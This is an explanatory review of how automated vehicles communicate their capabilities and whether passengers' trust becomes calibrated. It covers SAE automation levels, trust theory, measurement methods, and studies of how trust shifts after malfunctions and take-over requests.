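# How self-driving cars communicate their capability to passengers, and whether this calibrates trust

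## Automation levels, trust and calibration

In a self-driving car, sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Some of these cars steer and hold their speed on a motorway while the owner watches the road, and others carry paying passengers and have no steering wheel. The people inside have to judge what the car can handle, usually without technical knowledge of it. They rely on the car's name in the brochure, the manual, the pictures on the dashboard screen, perhaps a spoken message, and the way the car brakes and turns.

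Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the car can do. A driver who trusts a car too much may look away just before it needs help, while one who trusts it too little may leave a good system switched off. Calibrating trust is therefore different from increasing it, but Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still try to maximize trust regardless of the technology.

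### Who does the driving

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as *J3016*, published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that could drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next, and the person at the wheel has to know which.

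Under supervised automation (Level 2), the system steers and controls speed, while the human does everything else, including watching the road, spotting hazards and stepping in. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, drivers must be ready to take control "with or without warning". Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, describes a new Level 2 system due in Germany at the end of 2026. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h and can begin an overtaking manoeuvre by itself, but Mercedes-Benz says drivers must always be ready to take over. SAE International assigns roles according to the design of the system, so a person who neglects to watch the road is still the driver.

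Conditional automation (Level 3) does all the driving, including monitoring the road, in set conditions. The person may look away but must drive again when the car issues a take-over request. SAE International gives the example of a system for motorway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene it cannot get around. The system issues the request, and the person steers past the wreck. The car must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, which is a short time for someone who is busy writing an email. Some of these cars can pull onto a clear hard shoulder if nobody responds, but they cannot be relied on to do so everywhere, so safety still depends partly on the person.

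Carmakers disagree about whether to sell Level 3 automation. BMW has left it off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Volkswagen has started tests in Hefei, China, and wants to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

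A driverless car (Level 4) needs no human driver within its limits and must handle its own failures. SAE International requires it to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. In one of the standard's examples, a car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help; in other circumstances it may stop in its lane. Designers may prevent the people on board from intervening, to reduce the risk of a crash. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator allowed Zoox, an Amazon company, to charge for rides in a vehicle built without a place for a human driver, as Walford (2026) reports in *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*. Commercial robotaxis of this kind have no driving controls, so the people inside can only be passengers.

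All of these systems have an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the maker designed them for. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a glossary, gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, points out that no third party can determine a vehicle's complete operating domain by testing it, and concludes that manufacturers must describe it well enough for customers as well as regulators. Passengers can't find all the limits themselves either, so they depend on someone telling them or on the car making the limits clear at the time.

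### What trust rests on and where it comes from

Most researchers use the definition from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a human or a machine) will help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Both conditions matter because a passenger who knew exactly what the car would do next, or who had nothing at stake, would not need to trust it.

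Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far, such as taking a passenger through twenty junctions without a jolt. Process is how it works. A driver who knows that the car finds its lane by detecting painted lines will expect trouble in snow. Purpose is what the designers built it for and whether the person is using it that way, including whether the car is within its operating domain. Someone who knows that a feature is for motorway queues has reason to doubt it on a country lane, even if it has never failed there.

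People also infer one basis of trust from another, such as when they guess how a car works from its past performance, or the reverse. Trust with several bases tends to be steadier than trust with only one, but it is not necessarily accurate, since a mistaken belief about what a car is for can survive many uneventful trips. The channels of communication also seem to suit different bases, with names and manuals mostly conveying purpose, explanations conveying process, and the ride itself conveying performance.

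Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model sorts trust by its origin, and Walker and colleagues explain how it applies to cars. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the conditions of the moment, such as the weather, the traffic, the manoeuvre and how confident the person feels in their own driving. Learned trust comes from information and experience. Some of it forms before the first ride, from news reports and friends, and the rest, called dynamic learned trust, develops during use. For example, a passenger's trust might reflect a fondness for gadgets (dispositional), a crash they read about and ten smooth rides since (learned), and fog on the current ride (situational).

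Walker and colleagues see a weakness in how the model separates situational trust from learned trust. The two overlap because people learn from situations, and researchers have used the terms interchangeably. Walker and colleagues prefer to distinguish the expectations people bring to a car from the calibration that happens as they use it.

Valentine, Smit and Kim (2021), in *Designing for calibrated trust*, infer from Hoff and Bashir's model that a car's interface can influence only dynamic learned trust. That seems a little too strict. If situational trust depends partly on what the system does at the time, a well-timed warning about fog should shift it too. But their wider point, that trust starts forming long before passengers see the interface, is hard to dispute.

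### Trust is not reliance

Reliance is what a person does, such as looking away from the road or leaving the car in control. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the automation, which may or may not lead to reliance. A driver may trust a system but not use it because switching it on is too much trouble, while a passenger who distrusts a driverless taxi may take it anyway because no buses are running at two in the morning. Researchers therefore need both questionnaires to measure trust and observations of behaviour to measure reliance.

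Over-trust is more trust than the car's capability warrants, and under-trust is less. (Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", and Valentine and colleagues call over-trust "mistrust".) The corresponding failures of reliance are misuse, which is relying on automation in situations it can't handle, and disuse, which is rejecting it in situations it can. Both occurred before self-driving cars existed. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

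### The gap in each situation

Suppose that capability is the probability that a car gets through a situation without human help, and that a person's trust is the probability they expect. The gap in that situation is then

gap = trust − capability

A positive gap is over-trust, a negative gap is under-trust, and a gap of zero is perfect calibration. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) similarly describe ideal trust as corresponding exactly to what a system can do and how it actually performs, an idea they credit to Muir (1987).

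Calibration is more complicated when a car's capability varies by situation. A hypothetical car might handle a clear motorway with probability 0.99, a busy junction with probability 0.90, and roadworks in heavy rain with probability 0.60. Ana expects a probability of 0.83, the mean of the three, in every situation. Ben slightly underestimates the car but notices the differences between situations.

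| Situation | Capability | Ana expects | Ana's gap | Ben expects | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 0.99 | 0.83 | −0.16 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| Busy junction | 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Roadworks in rain | 0.60 | 0.83 | +0.23 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.05 |

Ana's trust matches the car's capability on average and Ben's does not, but Ana over-trusts the car by 0.23 where it is most likely to need help, while Ben is never off by more than 0.05. They differ in resolution, which is how much trust changes as capability changes between situations. Capability is 0.39 higher on the motorway than at the roadworks. Ben's trust is also 0.39 higher there, while Ana's is the same in both places. Lee and See describe poor resolution as a wide range of capability corresponding to a narrow range of trust. They add a related idea, specificity,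 which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A driver with specific trust might rely on the lane-keeping but park the car by hand.

If the maker added a reassuring display that raised everybody's trust by 0.05, Ben would become perfectly calibrated, but Ana's gap at the roadworks would grow from 0.23 to 0.28. Researchers who asked each of them for one overall trust rating would find the same rise in both, so they couldn't tell from the ratings that the display had helped Ben and misled Ana.

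Ordinary experience can mislead in a similar way. If 90 of every 100 situations are clear motorway, nine are junctions and one is roadworks, the car will cope about 98 times in 100. A rider who expects the same success rate in the roadworks over-trusts the car by 0.38. This is roughly why Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure experience by the range of situations a person has met rather than by hours or kilometres.

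The arithmetic makes calibration look more exact than it is. Trust is an attitude, and few people think of it as a probability. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also don't agree on where one situation ends and another begins for the person in the car. They argue that we can learn more about how people use automation by judging whether their trust suits it than by objectively measuring the balance. The subtraction is still useful because it separates how high trust is from whether it is high in the right situations, which a single trust score combines.

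### What a wrong guess costs a driver and a passenger

Over-trust is dangerous under supervised automation because the driver is the backup. Ana expects to step in at the roadworks about one time in six, but she will need to two times in five. If she is looking at her phone, no other safeguard is certain to catch the error. Under-trust does her much less harm, since she only tires herself by being too vigilant or loses the use of a feature she paid for. Under conditional automation she is allowed to look at her phone, so over-trust is dangerous when it leaves her unready for a take-over request, for instance because she is asleep.

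Walker and colleagues conclude that over-trust can cause serious safety problems at lower levels of automation, while the main risk at higher levels is less serious and is that people trust the car too little to use it. This must be right about taking over, since over-trust cannot delay a takeover in a car with no steering wheel. But passengers still decide whether to ride, stop the car, call for help, wear a seat belt, or get out.

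These choices do not all depend on trust to the same degree. A seat belt takes a second to fasten and may save a life, so it is worth wearing whether the chance of an untroubled trip is 0.99 or 0.60. Only someone who thinks the car infallible would have a reason to leave it off. Whether to ride is a closer call because it depends on the alternative. Suppose Ana and Ben would each rather wait for a taxi with a human driver if the chance of an untroubled trip is below 0.75. For a route through the wet roadworks, Ana expects 0.83 and rides, while Ben expects 0.55 and waits. Ben's estimate is slightly too low, but the true figure is also below 0.75, so he would have made the same choice if he had known it.

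Deciding whether to stop the car or get out is harder, because trusting the car too much or too little can cause harm. A passenger who trusts it too little may stop it in moving traffic when it was coping, while one who trusts it too much may do nothing and call nobody as it heads somewhere it should not go. If the car has stopped in a live lane, the passenger has to judge whether to stay put or get out among other vehicles. That judgement depends on whether the car has detected its own failure, warned the traffic behind and called for help, which is a separate capability from driving.

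## How trust and calibration are measured

Researchers infer trust from people's answers to questions, their behaviour in the car and their physical reactions, because they can't observe it directly. To judge whether that trust is calibrated, they also need to know how well the car drives, which many studies leave out.

### Questionnaires

The most widely cited questionnaire comes from Jian and colleagues, who published it in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or will cause harm. The other seven mostly express trust, for example that it is reliable or that the person feels confident in it. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

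The questionnaire score responds to capability. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 90 people a short description of a self-driving car that performed either well or badly. The good car scored 4.55 on average and the bad one 2.95. This difference is large, but a written description can make a fault more obvious than it would be to a passenger. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 measures, cites evidence that the questionnaire is less sensitive than others and biased towards positive answers.

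It is also unclear whether the 12 statements measure one thing. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested them on 1,485 people who watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers split into a trust factor and a distrust factor, which Scharowski and colleagues argue are distinct attitudes. Walker and colleagues think the second factor could be an artefact of how people respond to negatively worded statements. If distrust is separate, a friendly voice might make passengers more confident without making them less suspicious, and the average score would not show the difference.

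Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 statements and separates trust from some of the reasons for it. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), which presents a dataset on trust and comfort in automated vehicles, gives examples such as whether the system works consistently and accurately, whether the person can anticipate what it will do, and whether its developers had users' interests at heart. These correspond roughly to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. A researcher can therefore see whether an explanation made a car seem more understandable without making it seem more reliable.

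The wording of questionnaires can also cause problems. In *TRUCE-AV*, scores fell on a statement about having experience with similar systems, even though taking part in the study could not have reduced anyone's experience. Participants may have interpreted "similar" differently from the researchers, or differently from when they first answered. The HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires, rates Körber's scale at 62% on a quality checklist in its entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). One criticism is that the scale's final statements do not capture trust as Körber defined it, a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions.

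Researchers also use the scale for different purposes, so the "trust" reported in two papers can refer to different things. *Under pressure*, a 2023 simulator study of a ransomware attack on a car, used it to measure dispositional trust. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) averaged three of the scale's parts to measure trust in one particular system.

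The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving has six items about a specific situation. In the video study *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), participants answered adapted versions of two of them: how comfortable they would feel relying on the car in that situation, and whether they would rather rely on it or take control. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (Holthausen, 2020) found that scores differed between a video of a near failure and videos without one, and that situational trust was separable from general trust. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), answers to all six items changed with the system's accuracy. This scale suits measuring resolution better than the other two because researchers can repeat the items for a motorway, a junction and roadworks.

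General statements about trust are particularly ill-suited to supervised automation. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, a 2021 survey of owners, criticizes items such as "Overall, I can trust autonomous vehicles" for ignoring the driver's duty to supervise. Drivers who agree might mean only that the car keeps its distance well, or they might mean that they don't need to supervise it, which is clearly over-trust.

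Long questionnaires interrupt the ride, so researchers often save them for the end, when people may have forgotten how they felt earlier. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) instead asked drivers aloud, eight times per drive, how much they trusted the system at that moment. Repeating a single question can track how trust changes during a drive, but it doesn't show why it changes. Kohn and colleagues found that custom scales, often with one question, were more common than any published scale, which makes results hard to compare.

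### Behaviour

Eye-tracking cameras record how much of the time people look at the road and how long each glance away lasts. Someone who trusts the car should need to check it less. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between reported trust and monitoring, but Ebinger and colleagues note that other driving studies found none. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a 2019 study of people crossing a road in front of automated cars, the strongest correlation between trust and looking at the approaching cars was −0.34, so differences in trust accounted for about 12% of the differences in looking. Passengers may behave differently, but they also have reasons unrelated to trust for looking out of the window, such as car sickness or the view.

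An intervention, such as braking or switching the automation off, is a more direct sign that someone doesn't want to rely on the car, but it still needs interpreting. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may leave automation on because they have no attention to spare, and that people tend to step in when they trust themselves more than the machine. A confident driver may therefore take over even from a car they trust.

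When the car asks a person to take over, how quickly they respond depends on how ready they were to drive, and trust is only one influence on that readiness. Passengers in a driverless car can't take over, so researchers have to look at other choices, such as whether they press the stop button or book a second ride.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and pupils

Skin sensors detect the slight sweating that comes with arousal, and other sensors record heart rate. Both work continuously and don't depend on passengers' ability to describe their feelings. But Kohn and colleagues list both signals as measures of perceived risk as well as of trust. A passenger whose pulse quickens when a lorry pulls out may be afraid of the lorry but still trust the car. A steady pulse is no easier to interpret, since the passenger may trust the car or may not have noticed the lorry.

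Pupil size is hard to interpret as a measure of trust. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, a 2021 simulator study, drivers with low trust scanned the road more and had larger pupils. But pupils also widen with mental effort, so the difference may reflect the effort of scanning rather than low trust itself. *Trust evaluation of automated vehicles*, a systematic review by Hu, Xing and colleagues, describes physiological measures as a promising complement to questionnaires. That seems about right, since a jump in skin conductance can show when something alarmed a passenger, and a question can then establish what it was.

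### How well the measures agree

Questionnaire scores and behaviour sometimes change together. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people use conditional automation in a simulator, first in sunshine and then in heavy rain with a car that swerved slightly. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. Takeovers by the driver rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time drivers spent looking at a video on a tablet fell from 42% to 27%. These group averages don't show whether the drivers whose trust fell most also looked up most.

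Nkusi and colleagues got a more mixed result. Their 45 participants each made five simulated city drives with supervised automation. For 22 of them, the car handled everything until it failed at the end of the last drive. For the other 23, the car also reached five limits per drive, such as certain left turns, and prompted the driver to take over. Drivers of the limited car trusted it less (3.21 against 3.54 out of 5), but both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road. The simulator sounded a warning when drivers looked away for more than five seconds, which limited how much the groups could differ.

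At the end, the car drove towards a construction barrier without slowing or warning anyone, and the drivers who were used to its limits reacted sooner. Lower trust may have kept them alert. They had also practised taking over about 25 times, so their faster reactions don't measure trust alone.

### Telling calibration from persuasion

Researchers can't tell from a rise in trust scores whether a display has corrected under-trust or created over-trust. To find out, they have to vary the car's capability or compare people's trust with the car's measured performance.

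Suppose researchers test two interfaces, A and B, in a car that drives well and one that drives poorly, and passengers rate their trust from 1 to 7. The figures are invented.

| | Good car | Poor car | Good minus poor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interface | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Interface A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Interface B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Interface A persuades, because people trust the car more whether or not it deserves it. Interface B calibrates, because it helps them tell the cars apart. The number that matters is

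change in the good car − change in the poor car

which is 1 − 1 = 0 for A and 1 − (−1) = 2 for B. Statisticians call this an interaction. Researchers who tested only the good car would find the same one-point rise for both interfaces. If they tested both cars but reported only the average, they would prefer A and conclude that B had done nothing.

This two-by-two test shows whether trust follows capability, but not whether trust ends up at the right level, since nobody knows which score out of 7 is right for a given car. To check the level, researchers can ask passengers to predict how often the car will succeed and compare their predictions with its actual performance. Suppose the good car handles 19 of every 20 junctions and the poor one 16, and passengers expect 17 from both. An interface that shifts their expectations to 19 and 10 passes the two-by-two test, but turns slight over-trust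 in the poor car into severe under-trust. The test can also fail an interface that improves calibration, such as one that raises trust equally in two cars that people under-trusted equally.

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) used a two-factor design of this kind, varying both the information participants received about risk and whether the car made errors. Errors lowered trust, but the information had no detectable effect on the size of the drop. Participants noticed the difference in performance, but the experiment found no sign that the information helped them notice it.

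Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, complain that studies of explainable AI often judge calibration from general trust ratings without comparing them with the AI's performance. They showed 418 people 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each and compared the participants' trust ratings with the AI's accuracy on those cases. Telling people about the AI's limitations reliably affected calibration only in the case-by-case ratings, not in the general questionnaire.

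A trust score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because that also depends on how well the car drives. If a car regularly misses red lights, even moderate trust is too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose cut-offs for a general questionnaire about trust in technology, based on surveys about facial recognition and biometric payments. They treat complete trust as a sign of possible over-trust and very low trust as under-trust, though they advise researchers to consider the context.

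Performance is also hard to measure. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a stable benchmark, which many decisions lack. Driving has clearer right answers than most of the fields they discuss. For example, researchers can check whether a car stopped at a red light. But people may reasonably disagree about whether it should have waited behind a parked van or edged round it, so researchers need to define good performance before measuring it.

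For cars that talk, *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends varying the quality of the car's advice separately from the quality of its driving, to find out whether good conversation makes people expect good driving. It also treats what people later delegate to the car, and what they monitor, as stronger evidence of reliance than favourable ratings.

### Videos, simulators and real roads

To study how trust changes with a car's capability, researchers have to expose people to a car that fails, which is easiest where nobody can get hurt. In a video study, everyone sees the same events, and researchers can include a near miss and recruit hundreds of people cheaply. But the viewers don't feel the car brake and can't stop it. Participants in *What Did My Car Say?* who chose to "take control" were predicting what they would do, so their choices measured intention rather than reliance.

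A simulator adds a steering wheel and pedals, so researchers can record real interventions. But it doesn't put participants in danger, and vulnerability is part of the definition of trust. Ebinger and colleagues tried to create a sense of risk by telling drivers that half their payment depended on how well they drove in the rain, though everyone received the full amount afterwards. The risk of losing money may make people careful, but it is a weak substitute for the risk of a crash.

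People in a simulator also know they are in an experiment. In a study by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers whose car had worked perfectly tended to take longer glances away from the road over the first four drives, then shorter ones on the fifth, before anything had gone wrong. The researchers suggest these drivers knew it was the last session and expected a surprise. Of the 45 participants, 38 were men, and most were young.

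In a hidden-driver study, a person behind a screen or inside a fake seat drives an ordinary car while the passengers believe it is driving itself. Passengers feel real movement in real traffic, and the researchers don't need a working automated car. However, the car's capability is that of its human driver, so the researchers can't compare trust with the performance of an automated system. The driver can only make mistakes that are safe to act out, and some passengers may realise that a person is driving.

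Studies using real automated cars on public roads can measure trust under real danger and, if they run long enough, after extended use. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Trust did not level off until about the fifth drive, so a single session would have measured it before it stabilized.

Researchers who study trust on the road give up control over when the car fails. They cannot ethically make a car fail in traffic, and natural failures may be too rare to wait for. For example, if one car mishandles one junction in every 10,000 and another mishandles one in every 1,000, more than half the riders in the worse car would still have seen no failure after a month of crossing 20 junctions a day. They would have the same evidence about their car as most riders in the better one.

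## How trust changes with experience, failures and recovery

People's first drives confirm or correct the expectations they bring to a self-driving car. Walker and colleagues describe this as a loop. Drivers start with a mental model of how the car behaves, which shapes how much they trust and rely on the car in a given situation. They then see what the car does, judge whether relying on it was wise, and revise the model before the next situation.

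### An uneventful drive, a take-over request and a malfunction

Kraus and colleagues studied this loop in two simulator experiments, reported in *The more you know*. In the first, 31 people with an average age of 24 travelled along a motorway under conditional automation while playing Tetris on a tablet. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven manoeuvres, mostly overtaking, and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

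For the 15 people whose car never malfunctioned, average trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre. Across the whole sample, trust dipped briefly after a take-over request, from 5.52 to 5.28, and returned to 5.52 one manoeuvre later. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so even a correct request disappoints them. But a car that detects its limits and alerts the driver is safer than one that doesn't, so the dip did not necessarily correct over-trust.

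The other 16 people also experienced a malfunction halfway through. The car gave a visual and audible signal, switched on its indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, without explaining why. Trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 but returned to 5.74 at the next rating. By the seventh rating it was 5.99, which was not reliably different from trust in the flawless car.

That recovery in trust may have been reasonable, because the car had stopped safely after its own fault, or the drivers may have given too much weight to a few smooth manoeuvres. The experiment can't show which, because a simulated car that follows a script has no true failure rate to compare with their trust.

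A second take-over request, near the end, had a more lasting effect on trust. Trust in the flawless car fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and was 5.02 after one more automated manoeuvre. Kraus and colleagues leave open whether repeated requests lower trust permanently or drivers just need longer to regain it. In another simulator experiment, 122 students each took seven drives, and some met a failure or a take-over request on the fourth. Those students' trust only partly recovered afterwards.

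Trust has even less chance to recover when failures are repeated. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who each took four simulated drives. On every drive the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. A message told the driver to brake on two of the drives, and the other two had no warning. Drivers rated the car 4.66 out of 7 after failures with a warning and 3.90 after failures without one. Some of that difference is justified, because detecting a dangerous gap is a real capability. But the rating also covered whether drivers understood the car and agreed with it, so the warning may have raised the rating partly by making the car easier to understand.

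The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28% over a session in which they saw one simulated car tailgate four times. The statement was about automated vehicles in general, and many participants seem to have judged all such vehicles by the one they saw.

Failures do not always change trust measurably. In *Under pressure*, scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ before and after the simulated failures. Drivers who did not take back control reported higher trust than those who did, but it is unclear whether they left the car in control because they already trusted it, or trusted it more because they had done so and nothing bad happened.

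### Telling drivers about malfunctions in advance

In their second experiment, Kraus and colleagues tested whether advance information reduces the drop in trust after a malfunction. They divided 47 people into four groups of 11 to 13. Two groups heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. The other two learned that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors, and they practised with a malfunction and a safe stop. One group from each pair then experienced a malfunction during the main drive.

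The malfunction lowered trust from 5.60 to 5.13 among people with little information, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among the well-informed. Trust fell slightly more, from 5.73 to 5.61, in the well-informed group whose car kept working. Learning about the fault did not clearly lower initial trust either. Before the main drive, average trust was 5.19 with the extra information and 5.33 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

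Kraus and colleagues conclude that the information prevented the decline. This is promising, but the groups were tiny, and the researchers tested each group's drop separately without testing whether the drops differed between groups. The well-informed groups also received both an explanation and a rehearsal, so it is unclear which mattered. The explanation may have mattered more, because everyone in the first experiment had rehearsed a malfunction without hearing a reason, and trust still fell by 0.63 when another one happened.

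Steadier trust makes sense for drivers who already knew that glare would sometimes make the car stop. But to show better resolution, a study would need to find that informed drivers trusted the car less beside white lorries than on an empty road. Kraus and colleagues asked only about trust in the system as a whole.

### Why distance is a poor measure of experience

On an uneventful drive, people learn mainly how the car handles the situations they meet. Walker and colleagues measure experience by the number of distinct situations in which a person could assess the car. By that measure, a driver whose car has kept its lane through a thousand wide motorway bends is still inexperienced. Someone who has driven a tenth of the distance but has met tight bends, worn lane markings and heavy rain knows more about when lane-keeping works.

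A long run without errors can raise trust above what the car's capability justifies, because each smooth trip increases trust and nothing on the familiar route lowers it. Drivers also forget warnings about limits they never encounter. In the two-month study of adaptive cruise control, participants first read about the system in the owner's manual, but according to Walker and colleagues, the limits they never encountered on the road disappeared from their mental models.

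Growing trust can also keep drivers from seeing the evidence that would correct it. Walker and colleagues point out that activities such as reading stop drivers from observing the car, so a driver absorbed in a film won't notice it drifting towards the edge of its lane. Kamaraj et al. also cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to respond to a safety-critical situation when researchers had led them to trust the automation more.

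Walker and colleagues count recovery from errors as part of calibration. A driver who takes over after a sensor fails learns something about the car's limits and finds out whether they can cope with them. Passengers in a driverless car learn only about the limits, because they can watch an error but can't correct it.

### What twenty minutes on real roads taught drivers

A short drive can teach people a lot if it includes varied roads. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) studied 106 employees of a Dutch ministry who had never been in a car with supervised automation. Each drove for about 20 minutes on motorway, urban and rural roads, and also rode as a passenger. The cars were 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo. At the start and end of the session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted such a car to handle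 each of 12 situations without their taking over. Their ratings changed reliably for seven of the situations.

| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Bend on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Motorway at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
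| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Average trust across the 12 situations fell only from 3.29 to 3.10, but resolution, meaning how well trust tracks differences in the car's capability, improved much more. The gap between trust in ordinary traffic and trust with a deer on the road grew from 1.52 points to 2.42, and was still 2.35 two weeks later.

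Most of these changes in trust were in the right direction, given what the cars could do. The cars followed traffic well, but they sometimes strayed out of their lane on tight bends, could not merge by themselves when a lane ended, and had no animal detection. The fall in trust at night is harder to judge because the researchers did not measure how well the cars drove in the dark.

Most participants had felt the car stray on a bend, but none had encountered a deer. They may have inferred from the car's mistakes that it had other limits. But they had also heard an introductory talk, and an expert sat beside them explaining the system. The researchers can't separate these influences, because they had no comparison group that heard the talk without driving. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the lesson about deer would fade over months of motorway driving without encountering one, as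 the unused warnings about cruise control did.

Long-term owners seem to keep trusting the basic functions. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, they rated their trust in the car to maintain its speed and distance at 4.41 out of 5. However, people who distrusted these functions may have been less likely to buy such a car or keep using it.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

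Failures also differ in how easily people notice them. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there (a false alarm), everyone on board feels it. If it fails to detect a real pedestrian (a miss), a passenger who is reading may never know if the pedestrian steps back in time. Misses are usually more dangerous, but earlier research on other automated systems often found that false alarms did more harm to trust, partly because people start to ignore a system that gives too many of them.

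*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared misses and false alarms in a simulator. Thirty people, most of them students, each took 16 trips through fog to a junction. The car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and recommended braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. The car's advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the participant's group. When it was wrong, the car had either missed a pedestrian who was about to cross or raised a false alarm at an empty junction.

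| Advice correct | Advice followed | Trust (1 to 5) | Awareness of the situation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| 75% | 76% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 3.09 | 3.26 |

Trust rose with reliability, while participants' self-rated awareness of the situation fell. One woman in the group with perfect advice said that by the last few trips she had virtually stopped looking at the road. Her trust matched the car's reliability, but she would have struggled to notice its first mistake.

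Participants followed the advice almost exactly as often as it was right. But they could see the junction for themselves, and they made the correct choice in 98% of trials. The result is therefore weak evidence that passengers who can't check what the car has detected would match their reliance to its capability as closely.

The comparison between misses and false alarms is less convincing. Trust was slightly higher in the false-alarm scenarios (3.57 against 3.46), and awareness was higher in the miss scenarios (3.25 against 2.79). Li and colleagues suggest that participants found misses easier to spot and thought hitting a pedestrian was worse than stopping for nothing. But the scenarios also included trials where the car was right, and similar differences appeared in the group whose car never made an error. In that group, awareness averaged about 2.92 with a pedestrian and 2.56 without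 one, and trust was again about 0.1 lower with a pedestrian. The presence of a pedestrian, rather than the type of error, may therefore explain much of the result.

The statistics for trust are also doubtful. Li and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report the same test value (F = 2.844) for another comparison that was not significant (p = 0.092). Their experiment more strongly supports the claim that reliable automation reduces attention than the claim that people forgive false alarms more readily than misses.

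### Apologies, explanations and promises

A car could also try to repair trust by talking about its failure. Most of the evidence on trust repair comes from research on robots. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the usual strategies. Apologies are supposed to work by encouraging forgiveness, and explanations by informing people. In practice the strategies overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* notes that a full apology can express regret, explain the failure, accept responsibility, offer a remedy, promise improvement and ask for forgiveness.

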